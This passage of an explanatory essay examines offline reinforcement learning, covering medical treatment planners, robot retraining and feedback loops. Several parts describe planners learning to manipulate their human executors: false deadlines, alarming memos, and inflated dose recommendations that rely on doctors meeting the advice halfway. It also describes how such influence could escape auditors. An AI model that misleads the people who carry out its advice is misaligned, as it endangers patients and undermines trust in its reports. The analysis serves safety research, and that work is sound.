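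The planner's response to a takeover would depend heavily on how the file recorded it. If the file marked a takeover as a normal end to the week, with no further reward or penalty, it would be inside the data and the planner would have no special reason to avoid it. Li and colleagues deleted the hopper's falls because a recorded fall would have counted as staying within the data. Developers who want people to be able to interrupt a planner should therefore record the interruptions and what followed them.

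The depot could also train a second planner on the same file with every reward set to zero, and read its plans without carrying them out. If the second planner wrote as many false deadlines as the first, the records rather than the reward would be causing most of the problem.

### The good plan that nobody tried

Pessimism can make a planner underuse a good plan. The early start is the better plan, but a planner with $\alpha = 5$ uses it on fewer than one day in five. If the dispatchers had never tried it, a strongly pessimistic planner would never use it.

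*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example. An agent has 100 plays to divide between two slot machines. The records cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent plays the first machine every time, whatever the second pays. If the second pays out 90% of the time, the agent misses about 40 wins. An agent that tried the second machine a few times and remembered the results would lose little if it was bad and gain a lot if it was good.

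Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) made the general argument in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. In their example, most recorded drivers crossed a city on main roads, but a few took a side street that seemed quicker. A policy trained with ordinary value learning takes the side street and may get stuck, while a pessimistic policy always takes the main road. The best policy tries the side street and turns back if it meets traffic.

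The two approaches differ in how they treat the many possible worlds $M$ that fit the records:

$$\text{pessimistic: } \max_\pi \min_{M} J(\pi, M) \qquad\qquad \text{Bayesian: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J(\pi, M)\big]$$

The pessimistic learner chooses the policy that does best in the worst of these worlds, while the Bayesian learner chooses the one that does best on average across them. Because the true world is uncertain, the Bayesian learner's best policy usually depends on what it has observed since it started acting. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that depends only on the current situation can do far worse, no matter how pessimistic it is.

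### An adaptable starting point instead of a final rule

In a 2026 position paper, Ni and colleagues argue that when a system will go on learning, offline training should produce an adaptable starting policy. This policy should retain information about what has happened, keep some probability on promising actions that the records barely cover, and correct itself when those actions fail. Pessimism makes this harder, because later reinforcement learning often just changes how frequently a model uses behaviours it already has. If offline training has almost eliminated an action, the system may never rediscover it.

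The experimental evidence is respectable but incomplete. Ni, Derman and colleagues built NEUBAY, a Bayesian learner that trains a policy with memory inside 100 learned world models, without penalizing uncertainty. To limit overestimation, it simulates hundreds of steps ahead, which reduces the weight given to the estimated value of the final state. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but less than 1% after 500. The simulation stops early if the models' predictions differ more than they ever do on the recorded data.

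NEUBAY achieved the best scores yet on 7 of 33 datasets, and did relatively well when the data were poor. Pessimistic methods were usually better when the data showed a narrow range of moderately good behaviour. On data from a moderately skilled hopper, NEUBAY scored 54.2, and adding a penalty for uncertainty raised this to 105.8. On average across the 12 D4RL datasets for simulated walking robots, a small penalty barely changed the score, and a very large one cut it from 80.1 to 57.4. Like Li and colleagues, the researchers tuned their settings using performance in the real environment.

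If a planner must not learn from its own plans, the kind of adaptation its developers allow matters. Fine-tuning on the results is plainly feedback. Adapting through memory alone is less clear, because the network's weights never change. In the two-worlds test, the same file would produce the same planner whether or not drivers later obeyed its deadlines. But the two copies would soon act differently, because the one whose drivers obeyed could try a false deadline, see the vans return early and write more false deadlines.

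So training would still put no pressure on the planner to influence execution, but it would have taught the planner how to discover which kinds of influence work. This seems worse for safety than a fixed preference for false deadlines, because auditors could find that preference by reading sample plans before release, whereas an adaptive planner's behavior will depend on drivers it has not encountered yet.

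Developers could prevent this by never showing the planner any results, but then it has little to adapt to. If a planner issues one plan and learns nothing afterwards, trying an uncertain plan is just a gamble. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, an essay that accompanies the position paper, accepts that pessimism is appropriate when people use a policy directly and it cannot adapt, and that trying unrecorded actions can be unacceptable in fields such as healthcare.

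## Treatment planners learned from hospital records

Hospitals can't test unfinished planners on patients, whereas robot researchers could tune their pessimistic learners by running trial agents and comparing the scores. Developers of treatment planners therefore use old records twice, first to train the planner and then to estimate how well it would have done. Clinicians would be the executors, reading the planner's recommendations and deciding which treatments to give.

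### A planner for sepsis

The best-known example is a system for treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and practice varies widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which recommends doses of both.

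The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups, which served as the states. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 possible actions. The only reward, given at the end, was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. The discount factor was 0.99.

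The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, used the counts to build a table of transition probabilities, and calculated the policy with the highest expected return. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which is a crude form of pessimism. They repeated this for 500 clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on other records from the same hospital.

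On 79,073 stays in other American intensive-care units, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

If we ignore discounting, a value of $V$ corresponds to a death rate of $(100 - V)/200$, which is about 22% for the doctors and 8% for the AI Clinician. Ignoring the discount makes these figures somewhat too high, since the true hospital death rate was 16.4%. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the planner would prevent almost two thirds of the deaths. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years, so an improvement this large needs strong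 evidence.

### Giving no drugs scored better than the doctors

For comparison, the researchers had also evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy beat the doctors in most of the 500 models. They suspected a fault in the model or in the evaluation, because it is hard to believe that withholding these treatments from every sepsis patient would save lives.

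They rebuilt the system with 5,366 patients and one-hour steps. In their published example, the rebuilt system recommended no treatment for hours while a patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. They also argued that four-hour steps can hide cause and effect. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the summary of that step may show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and a model could learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug.

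Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready for use on patients. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and included only patients who received both treatments, so one odd case from that model revealed little about the original. This objection seems fair. Komorowski and colleagues had rewarded survival instead of blood pressure because treatments that improve short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival.

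Their reply about unusual recommendations is less reassuring. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had received it, so there was little evidence for those recommendations.

They explained that the evaluation of the no-drug policy counts only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. The explanation is right, but it implies that the method can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors. A policy that gave plenty of vasopressors overall could still gain an unfair advantage by differing from doctors' decisions mainly in cases that tend to end badly.

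Related systems did learn to undertreat. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including Komorowski, trained a standard reinforcement learner on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no comparable patients who went untreated, so the learner rated minimal treatment above treatments with known bad results. The passive Atari agents made the same kind of mistake, but it only lowered their game scores. The AI Clinician excluded rare transitions, which offers some protection against this mistake.

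Gottesman and colleagues also found that how developers set up the problem could greatly change a planner's advice. A planner that controlled only whether to put a patient on a breathing machine recommended it too often, because it had no other treatment to recommend. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the planner's options. When they sorted the same records into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

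### How 3,855 patients became 25

Estimating from logged data how a policy would perform, without using it, is called off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's evaluation used importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. For patient $i$, the weight is

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_\beta$ the doctors' behaviour policy. The weighted version of the method then estimates the policy's value as

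$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The denominator makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

Suppose a planner recommends one treatment at each of 13 steps, and doctors choose that treatment 70% of the time. Only patients whose doctors chose the recommended treatment at all 13 steps have any weight in the estimate. Their share is $0.7^{13}$, or about 1%, which is about 37 of 3,855 patients. Each of those 37 represents about 100 patients, so a single death among them can change the estimate noticeably.

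Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had a nonzero weight under the learned policy. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because shorter stays offer fewer chances for the policy and the doctors to disagree. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action gave only 167 patients a nonzero weight.

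Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by assuming that the AI Clinician followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and otherwise chose one of the other 24 actions. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but most have weights close to zero. If doctors choose the recommended action 70% of the time and one alternative 30% of the time, a single choice of the alternative makes a patient's weight about 1,000 times smaller than if the doctor had followed the recommendation.

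Importance weighting also can't represent patients who are missing from the records. Suppose 900 patients have mild sepsis and 100 have severe sepsis. Doctors treat half the mild patients, and 5% of both the treated and the untreated die. They treat all the severe patients, and 40% die, so the overall death rate is 8.5%. To evaluate a policy of never treating anyone, the method uses only the 450 untreated mild patients and estimates a death rate of 5%. It can't correct this estimate by giving untreated severe patients more weight, because the records contain none.

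The other evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients did best when their doses matched its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a policy that picked treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Patients also seemed to do best when their treatment matched either of these policies, and for vasopressors the graphs looked the same as the learned policy's. Most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest ones, so the difference between a patient's dose and the recommended dose mostly measures how large the patient's dose was. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

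*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) concluded that methods for learning treatment planners from hospital records will be most reliable for refining existing practice. Advice that differs more from what doctors already do might improve care more, but it is harder to tell from the records whether it would.

### OVISS and the vasopressin rule

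*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), a later study by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (JAMA, 2025), used reinforcement learning to find a rule for a related decision, when to start the drug vasopressin. Patients in septic shock, when sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Guidelines suggest considering vasopressin as a second drug if norepinephrine is not enough, but nobody knows the best time to start it.

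The planner learned from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and decided each hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. The researchers then applied the planner to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, while doctors had given it to 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were lower when treatment matched the planner's recommendations (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

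This comparison is much better than the dose graphs because it adjusts for how ill each patient was from hour to hour. But doctors decided whose treatment followed the rule, whereas a trial would have decided this by chance. Whatever led doctors to act as the rule would have done may also have helped their patients. For example, Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that doctors who start vasopressin early may also watch their patients more closely. The records also left out where the infection was and when doctors dealt with its source, such as by draining an abscess.

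The E-value measures how strong an unrecorded confounder of this kind would have to be to explain a result completely. When deaths are common, the usual approximation first turns the odds ratio into a risk ratio, $RR = \sqrt{1/0.81} \approx 1.11$, and then gives

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} \approx 1.46$$

An unrecorded factor associated with both agreement and survival by a ratio of 1.46 could therefore explain the whole benefit. An association of that size is not very strong, and the quality of a hospital's general care could plausibly be that strongly associated with both.

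Other checks gave mixed results. Agreement with the rule did not predict whether patients died in odd- or even-numbered hours, an outcome it should not affect. But the association with survival was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, and its confidence interval included 1.

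The records also contain few examples of doctors doing exactly what the rule recommends. Among the 10,217 patients, the rule recommended vasopressin for about 6,500 who never received it. Another 2,362 patients received it as the rule recommended, but doctors started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them.

### What randomised trials found

Two earlier randomised trials, VASST in 2008 and VANISH in 2016, compared vasopressin with norepinephrine. Neither found a significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for critical-care doctors. The trials did not test the timing in the OVISS rule, so they do not refute it. Kalimouttou and colleagues point out that patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit more from vasopressin in VASST, which would support starting it earlier, but the evidence for that difference was weak ($p = 0.10$).

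Researchers have since set up trials of when to start vasopressin. The *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* enrolled 2,050 patients to compare a higher and a lower threshold for starting it. A smaller trial, *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, is designed for 300 patients and uses computer alerts to prompt doctors at one of two norepinephrine dose ranges. Both trials test simple thresholds, so they could show whether starting earlier helps but not whether the learned rule identifies the right patients.

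In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, published in June 2026, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 patients with septic shock to less fluid and earlier vasopressors or to more fluid and later vasopressors. Compared with usual practice, the AI Clinician's recommendations leaned towards the first approach on average. Patients assigned to that approach received about 1.1 litres less fluid over the first day, and 86.5% of them received vasopressors, compared with 67.6% of the others.

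Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −2.7 to 2.7 days. The group given less fluid had fewer cases of fluid on the lungs (0.6% against 5.0%). The 90-day result counts against the simplest explanation for the AI Clinician's high score, that doctors generally gave too much fluid and too little vasopressor. A planner might still help by giving some patients less fluid and others more, which the trial did not test.

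### When the reward measures how ill the patient was

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, August 2026) set out to show how easily records can produce a false improvement. Rhee trained planners on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose among six drug strategies for preventing further clots, once during emergency care and again at discharge. The reward came mainly from patients' disability three months later, rated on a seven-level scale.

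The main planner used conservative Q-learning, and Rhee estimated its gain over the doctors with fitted Q-evaluation. This method trains a fresh value function for the finished policy $\pi$, repeatedly adjusting it towards

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

It never searches for the action with the highest estimate, so it avoids one source of overestimation. Rhee then removed baseline prognosis from the reward. A separate model predicted each patient's outcome from what doctors knew before treatment, and the reward became the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes.

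| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for getting worse in the first three days | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, prognosis removed | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

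Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. Suppose 100 patients have mild strokes and 100 have severe ones. Whichever drug they get, 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe patients recover well. Doctors give drug A to 80 mild patients and 20 severe ones, and drug B to everyone else. The recovery rate is then 68% with drug A and 32% with drug B.

A value function that perfectly separated mild from severe strokes would show no difference between the drugs. One that could not separate them at all would assign a value of 0.68 to giving everyone drug A, compared with 0.50 under the doctors, a gain of 0.18 from a useless change. A real value function learns from hundreds of features and will usually fall in between. If the reward is instead the actual outcome minus the expected outcome (0.8 for a mild stroke and 0.2 for a severe one), it averages zero for both drugs, so the false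 gain disappears even if the value function cannot separate mild from severe strokes.

The correction can also remove part of a real benefit. Suppose drug A raises everyone's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, from 70% to 80% in mild cases and from 20% to 30% in severe ones. The average recovery rates are then 78% and 22%, and a model that predicts outcomes from severity alone will learn these averages. They include some of drug A's benefit, especially in mild cases, where more patients received it. Subtracting them from the patients' outcomes therefore reduces drug A's measured advantage to 6.4 points. Rhee estimates that the correction removed at most 27% of any real benefit in the stroke data, which is not enough to explain the fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025.

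Even the largest three-month estimate was only +0.0101, or about 0.06 of a level on the disability scale. The doctors in this registry already followed guidelines closely, which left little to improve. Nearly all the patient information was the same at both decisions, so the study is a poor test of planning over many steps.

The +0.0101 result's E-value of 18.37 is not comparable with the much lower 1.46 in OVISS. Rhee used an unusual conversion based on the estimate divided by its standard error, so a larger dataset could produce a higher E-value without any larger benefit. Rhee also points out that an E-value concerns unrecorded factors, while severity was in the records.

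Importance weighting would have been useless here because its effective sample was 0.21% of the patients. The planners' own value functions were no better, giving estimates 5 to 131 times as high as fitted Q-evaluation did across about 450 training runs.

Fitted Q-evaluation can go wrong too. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used it to evaluate a planner for steroid doses, and reported a value of 1.94 for the planner and 1.84 for the doctors. These figures are hard to reconcile with the records. Survival earned +1 and death −1, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the average final reward under the doctors was about 0.23. One version of the reward also gave up to 0.15 a day for improvement, for at most seven days, but even that could hardly raise the doctors' true average above 1.3. If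 the method overrates the doctors' policy by this much, the planner's lead of 0.10 is little evidence that it is better.

### Planners that change less

Some developers have followed the advice to stay close to existing practice. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a planner that decides each day whether a patient should receive a drug that removes excess fluid. They trained it on four years of records from a Michigan hospital and evaluated it on the fifth. They penalised uncertain actions and left the choice to clinicians wherever neither option seemed to affect survival much.

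Of the 60 patient states, the planner deferred to clinicians in 36, recommended what most of them already did in 22, and clearly disagreed in only two. For the patients affected by those disagreements, the estimated death rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. This estimate is more believable than the AI Clinician's because it rests on many patients who received the recommended treatment, but it could still be confounded. A planner like this also has little chance of finding a much better way to treat patients.

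Prospective tests on patients are rare, and nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of the AI Clinician or the OVISS rule. One of the few planners that has been tested prospectively is for insulin treatment. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to train a model of how blood sugar responds to treatment. Their planner learned partly by reinforcement learning inside that model and partly by imitating doctors.

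In a test on 40 past cases, its doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors' doses and 0.95 for senior doctors'. The researchers then used the planner to treat 16 patients. Their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none of them had severely low blood sugar. But the trial had no control group, and blood sugar often improves when patients with poorly controlled diabetes receive closer attention in hospital. The trial suggests that the planner was safe enough to study further, but doesn't show that it was better than a doctor.

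Trials also complicate the safety argument for fixed data, because that argument requires developers not to choose between planners by the results of the planners' own advice. Deciding once whether to release a finished planner creates little selection pressure. But a developer who repeatedly ran trials and kept the planner with the best results would favour anything that improved those results, including advice that was better at persuading doctors.

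### Doctors do not simply follow the advice

None of these planners could have learned from its records how to persuade doctors. The AI Clinician's actions are doses that patients received, and no planner was advising the doctors who chose them. In the model it learned from, a dose leads directly to an outcome, but in a hospital the planner would first have to persuade a doctor to give that dose. The records contain no examples of this step, so these studies can't show whether training on records would teach a planner to exploit it.

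Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied that missing step in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their sepsis adviser finds similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, and recommends the combination with the lowest estimate. It does not use reinforcement learning. In an importance-weighted evaluation on 6,928 patients, it scored better than doctors overall. Its advantage disappeared for patients with many abnormal signs and for patients whose suitable treatments varied widely, complex cases of the kind where doctors would most want help.

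The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care doctors up to six such complex written cases. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without advice, although this difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many seem to have used it as a starting point and chosen a slightly different treatment.

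The advice still strongly influenced doctors, even though the adviser had not been trained to persuade them. They chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time when they saw the advice and 8.0% when they did not, and the increase was not clearly larger when the advice was good.

Hospitals that use treatment planners will probably begin to record the planner's advice alongside the treatment and the outcome, and a planner trained on those records could learn to influence doctors. Suppose the best vasopressor dose for a patient is 0.2 units, but doctors would normally give 0.1 and tend to settle halfway between their own choice and the recommendation. An honest recommendation of 0.2 then leads to a dose of 0.15, while a recommendation of 0.3 leads to the best dose. If past advice varied enough to show this pattern, a planner that scored its recommendations by how patients fared would learn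 to recommend 0.3. Patients would do better on average, but a doctor who came to trust the planner enough to follow its advice fully would give too high a dose.

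## The π*0.6 robot model: retraining on records of the system's own behaviour

Once hospitals record a planner's advice alongside the outcomes, any later planner trained on those records also learns from the effects of the earlier planner's advice. Some robot developers already train this way on purpose. In _π*0.6_ (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced a robot model of the same name, which makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. The model improved by retraining on records of its own attempts. Each retraining used a fixed file, as in offline reinforcement learning, but after the first stage the file contained the results of the previous model's actions.

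The robot carries out its own movements, so it has no separate executor to persuade. The experiments are most useful for measuring how much performance a developer loses by stopping after the purely offline stage.

### How RECAP labels actions

The model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs arm movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in _π*0.6_, call the training method RECAP. It starts by training a value function on recorded episodes to predict how much longer the task will take. Each step subtracts one point and a failed episode ends with a large penalty, so a value of −2,000 means the robot should succeed in about 2,000 steps. The value function learns from the recorded totals rather than from its own later estimates, so it avoids the bootstrapping errors that build up in ordinary value learning.

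The next step is to judge every recorded action by its advantage, which compares the situation 50 steps later with what the value function expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. If the value function predicts 2,000 more steps now and 1,900 more after the robot has taken 50, the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction, and the advantage is $-50 - 1{,}900 + 2{,}000 = +50$. If the robot instead crumples the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 2,300, the advantage is −350. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get a positive label, and the rest get a negative one. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own behaviour counts as positive.

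The policy is then trained with supervised learning to predict the recorded action, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. When the robot is running, the label is always positive. The Decision Transformer works in much the same way, but RECAP labels each action separately, so a good grasp can be labelled positive even if the robot later drops the shirt. The value function also removes some of the luck by averaging over what usually happens later, but a lucky accident within the 50 steps still makes a bad action look good.

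Sometimes an expert takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. RECAP labels all the expert's actions positive, whatever the value function predicts.

### What the offline stage achieved alone

The first stage used only human demonstrations, tens of thousands of hours from many tasks and several kinds of robot. The labels let the model distinguish better demonstrations from worse ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of each target task with every label fixed as positive, so this step was plain imitation. The robots started collecting their own attempts only after that.

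The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares the final model with the one from the offline stage.

| Task | Data added after the offline stage | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% after one round |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 attempts and 287 episodes with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures fell by about half |
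| Making a double espresso | 414 attempts and 429 episodes with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures fell by about half |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts and 360 episodes with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput fell, then doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

The offline stage alone therefore reached less than half the final throughput on varied laundry and espresso, and about two thirds on T-shirts and shorts. Amin and colleagues found that the offline stage worked better than ordinary supervised training, but they give its scores only in charts. Their descriptions of the espresso results are also hard to reconcile. If failures fell by half and the final success rate was above 90%, the offline model must have succeeded more than 80% of the time. But Physical Intelligence also reports that the success rate more than doubled, which would put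 the offline model below 50%.

Part of the gain may have come from having more data on the right task. The researchers tested the robots in the same setting where the robots had collected their attempts, but did not give the offline model an equal amount of new human demonstrations from that setting. The conference version of the paper (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial control, a model trained on the demonstrations and corrections but not on the robot's own attempts. It did worse than the full method at folding T-shirts and shorts. Even this control included some feedback, because experts correct the mistakes that the current model makes.

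More experience was not enough without a good learning method. Two other reinforcement learning methods, applied to the same robot data, barely improved on the results of the offline stage.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the offline model often failed. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment.

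*ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports exact success rates for Evo-RL, a similar method trained on far less data. After one round of 20 attempts per task, with human help, the robot wiped a table successfully in 18 of 20 tests, up from 14 for the supervised model it started from. After two rounds of folding clothes, it succeeded in 18 of 20 tests, up from 15. The samples are small, but success rose on both tasks.

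### Ten offline rounds

In each round, RECAP restarts from the first-stage model and trains it on all the data collected so far for the task. Amin and colleagues do this to stop the model drifting over several rounds. Restarting doesn't remove the feedback, because the data includes the results of earlier models.

The planner that writes memos shows how much this can matter. In the original records, half the memos were alarming. They led to success 54% of the time, against 40% for plain ones. With one memo per project and success as the only reward, a memo beats expectation exactly when its project succeeds, so a planner asked for a positive label imitates the successes. Suppose each round trains only on the memos that the last planner wrote. If $p_k$ is the share of alarming memos after round $k$, then

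$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = \frac{0.54}{0.40} \times \frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = 1.35 \times \frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

The share of alarming memos rises from 50% to 57% after one round, 82% after five and 95% after ten. If the developers had instead trained ten planners on the original file, each would have written alarming memos 57% of the time.

In a second world, the team stops reacting to a memo's tone once the original file closes, and alarming memos then succeed only 30% of the time. The first planner is the same in both worlds, and 57% of its memos are alarming. In the second world, the odds of an alarming memo then fall by a quarter each round, so only 9% of the tenth planner's memos are alarming. Although every round was offline, the difference between 95% in the first world and 9% in the second comes entirely from how people responded to the planners' own memos.

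In the first world, the success rate over all projects rises from 47% to 53%, so the developers would see steady progress. But among the projects the team carries out, the rate falls from 67% to 61%.

Repetition also weakens the case for imitation as a safer alternative to maximising a score. If $s(a)$ is the success rate of memo $a$ and $\pi_0$ is the original human policy, the policy after $k$ rounds is

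$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, s(a)^k$$

This is exactly the policy that maximises the reward $\log s(a)$ with a KL penalty of strength $1/k$. Ten rounds of imitation therefore have the same effect as maximising that reward with a penalty of strength $1/10$. Rare behaviour can become common this way. If one memo in a thousand used a manipulative trick that always worked, those memos would make up 0.2% of the total after one round and nearly half after ten.

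RECAP keeps its earlier data, which slows this feedback. If each round adds an equal number of new memos to all the old ones, alarming memos reach about 70% after ten rounds instead of 95%. The online Decision Transformer, which Qinqing Zheng, Amy Zhang and Aditya Grover published in 2022, keeps less of its old data. After offline training, it acts with a high requested return, stores the episode with the return it actually earned, discards the oldest stored episode and trains again. Both systems train on the results of their own behaviour, but the online Decision Transformer can do so sooner because its rounds can be as short as one episode, while RECAP's last for hundreds.

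The new records can also become less varied. In simulated online training, Kong and colleagues found that a robot's attempts grew more alike while its performance levelled off too early. Training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 attempts worked as well as training on all of them. In the memo example, only one new memo in twenty is plain after ten rounds, so a developer who later wanted to reward plain memos would have few recent examples to train on.

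People can affect RECAP's training in two ways. Human raters decide whether each attempt succeeded, so anything that looks like success to them counts as success. The experts who take over could also distort the labels. Suppose that after a bad grasp the robot needs 3,000 more steps on its own but only 800 if an expert takes over, and that experts take over half the time. The value function would learn to predict 1,900 steps after a bad grasp. If it predicted 2,000 after a mediocre grasp, it would rate the bad grasp higher because experts often step in after bad ones. Amin and colleagues do not report this problem, and interruptions may take more time than they save. But a planner could learn to rely on its executors in the same way if they sometimes rescue its bad plans.

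### Choosing models by live results

Feedback can return even if no record of the system's behaviour enters the training data, because developers often choose among models by how well they work in practice. Estimates from old records are usually too unreliable for this choice, and Bozkurt and colleagues found that training runs differing only in random seed can produce very different policies. After each live episode, their method forecasts how well every candidate will perform with further training, and uses the one with the highest optimistic forecast for the next episode.

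A single round of picking the best of ten planners makes any given kind of planner at most ten times as likely to be released as picking one at random would. If one training run in a thousand produces a planner that is good at manipulating its executors, the chance of releasing such a planner rises from 0.1% to at most 1%. But if the developers train the next ten candidates from the winner and choose again, the factor of ten can apply again. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found in toy environments that an outer selection loop of this kind can reveal an incentive for a system to shift its own inputs, which ordinary training had hidden.

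Choosing settings by live results is harder to notice, since the final training run may look entirely offline. For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues found that training on good demonstrations gave reliable but slow robots, so they labelled only the best 10% of actions positive. They also restart each round from the first-stage model because that worked better. They describe several such choices as working well empirically. Such tuning is normal engineering, but it means an auditor who wants to rule out feedback has to examine the discarded runs as well as the final one.

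### Learning from another model's trial and error

Language-model developers have begun to train new models on stored attempts rather than on the new models' own outputs. In *REGEN*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) first used online reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, for mathematics, programming and following instructions. This produced about 800,000 logged attempts, which developers usually throw away. The researchers then trained a new model on 140,000 of them, half successes and half failures, without having it write any answers during training.

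The loss makes successful answers more likely and failed ones less likely. For a failed answer $y$ to question $x$, it multiplies the push by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the new model and $\mu$ the model that wrote the answer. Once the new model has become unlikely to write a bad answer, training stops pushing against it, which prevents old failures from dominating.

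Chen and colleagues compared offline training with a method in which the new model writes its own answers and the specialists provide feedback on every word. On the MATH benchmark, the offline model scored 58.4% and the model trained on its own answers scored 57.3%, up from 53.6% before training. On the strict measure of following instructions, the offline model scored lower, at 64.3% against 67.8%. Offline training processed text about five times as fast.

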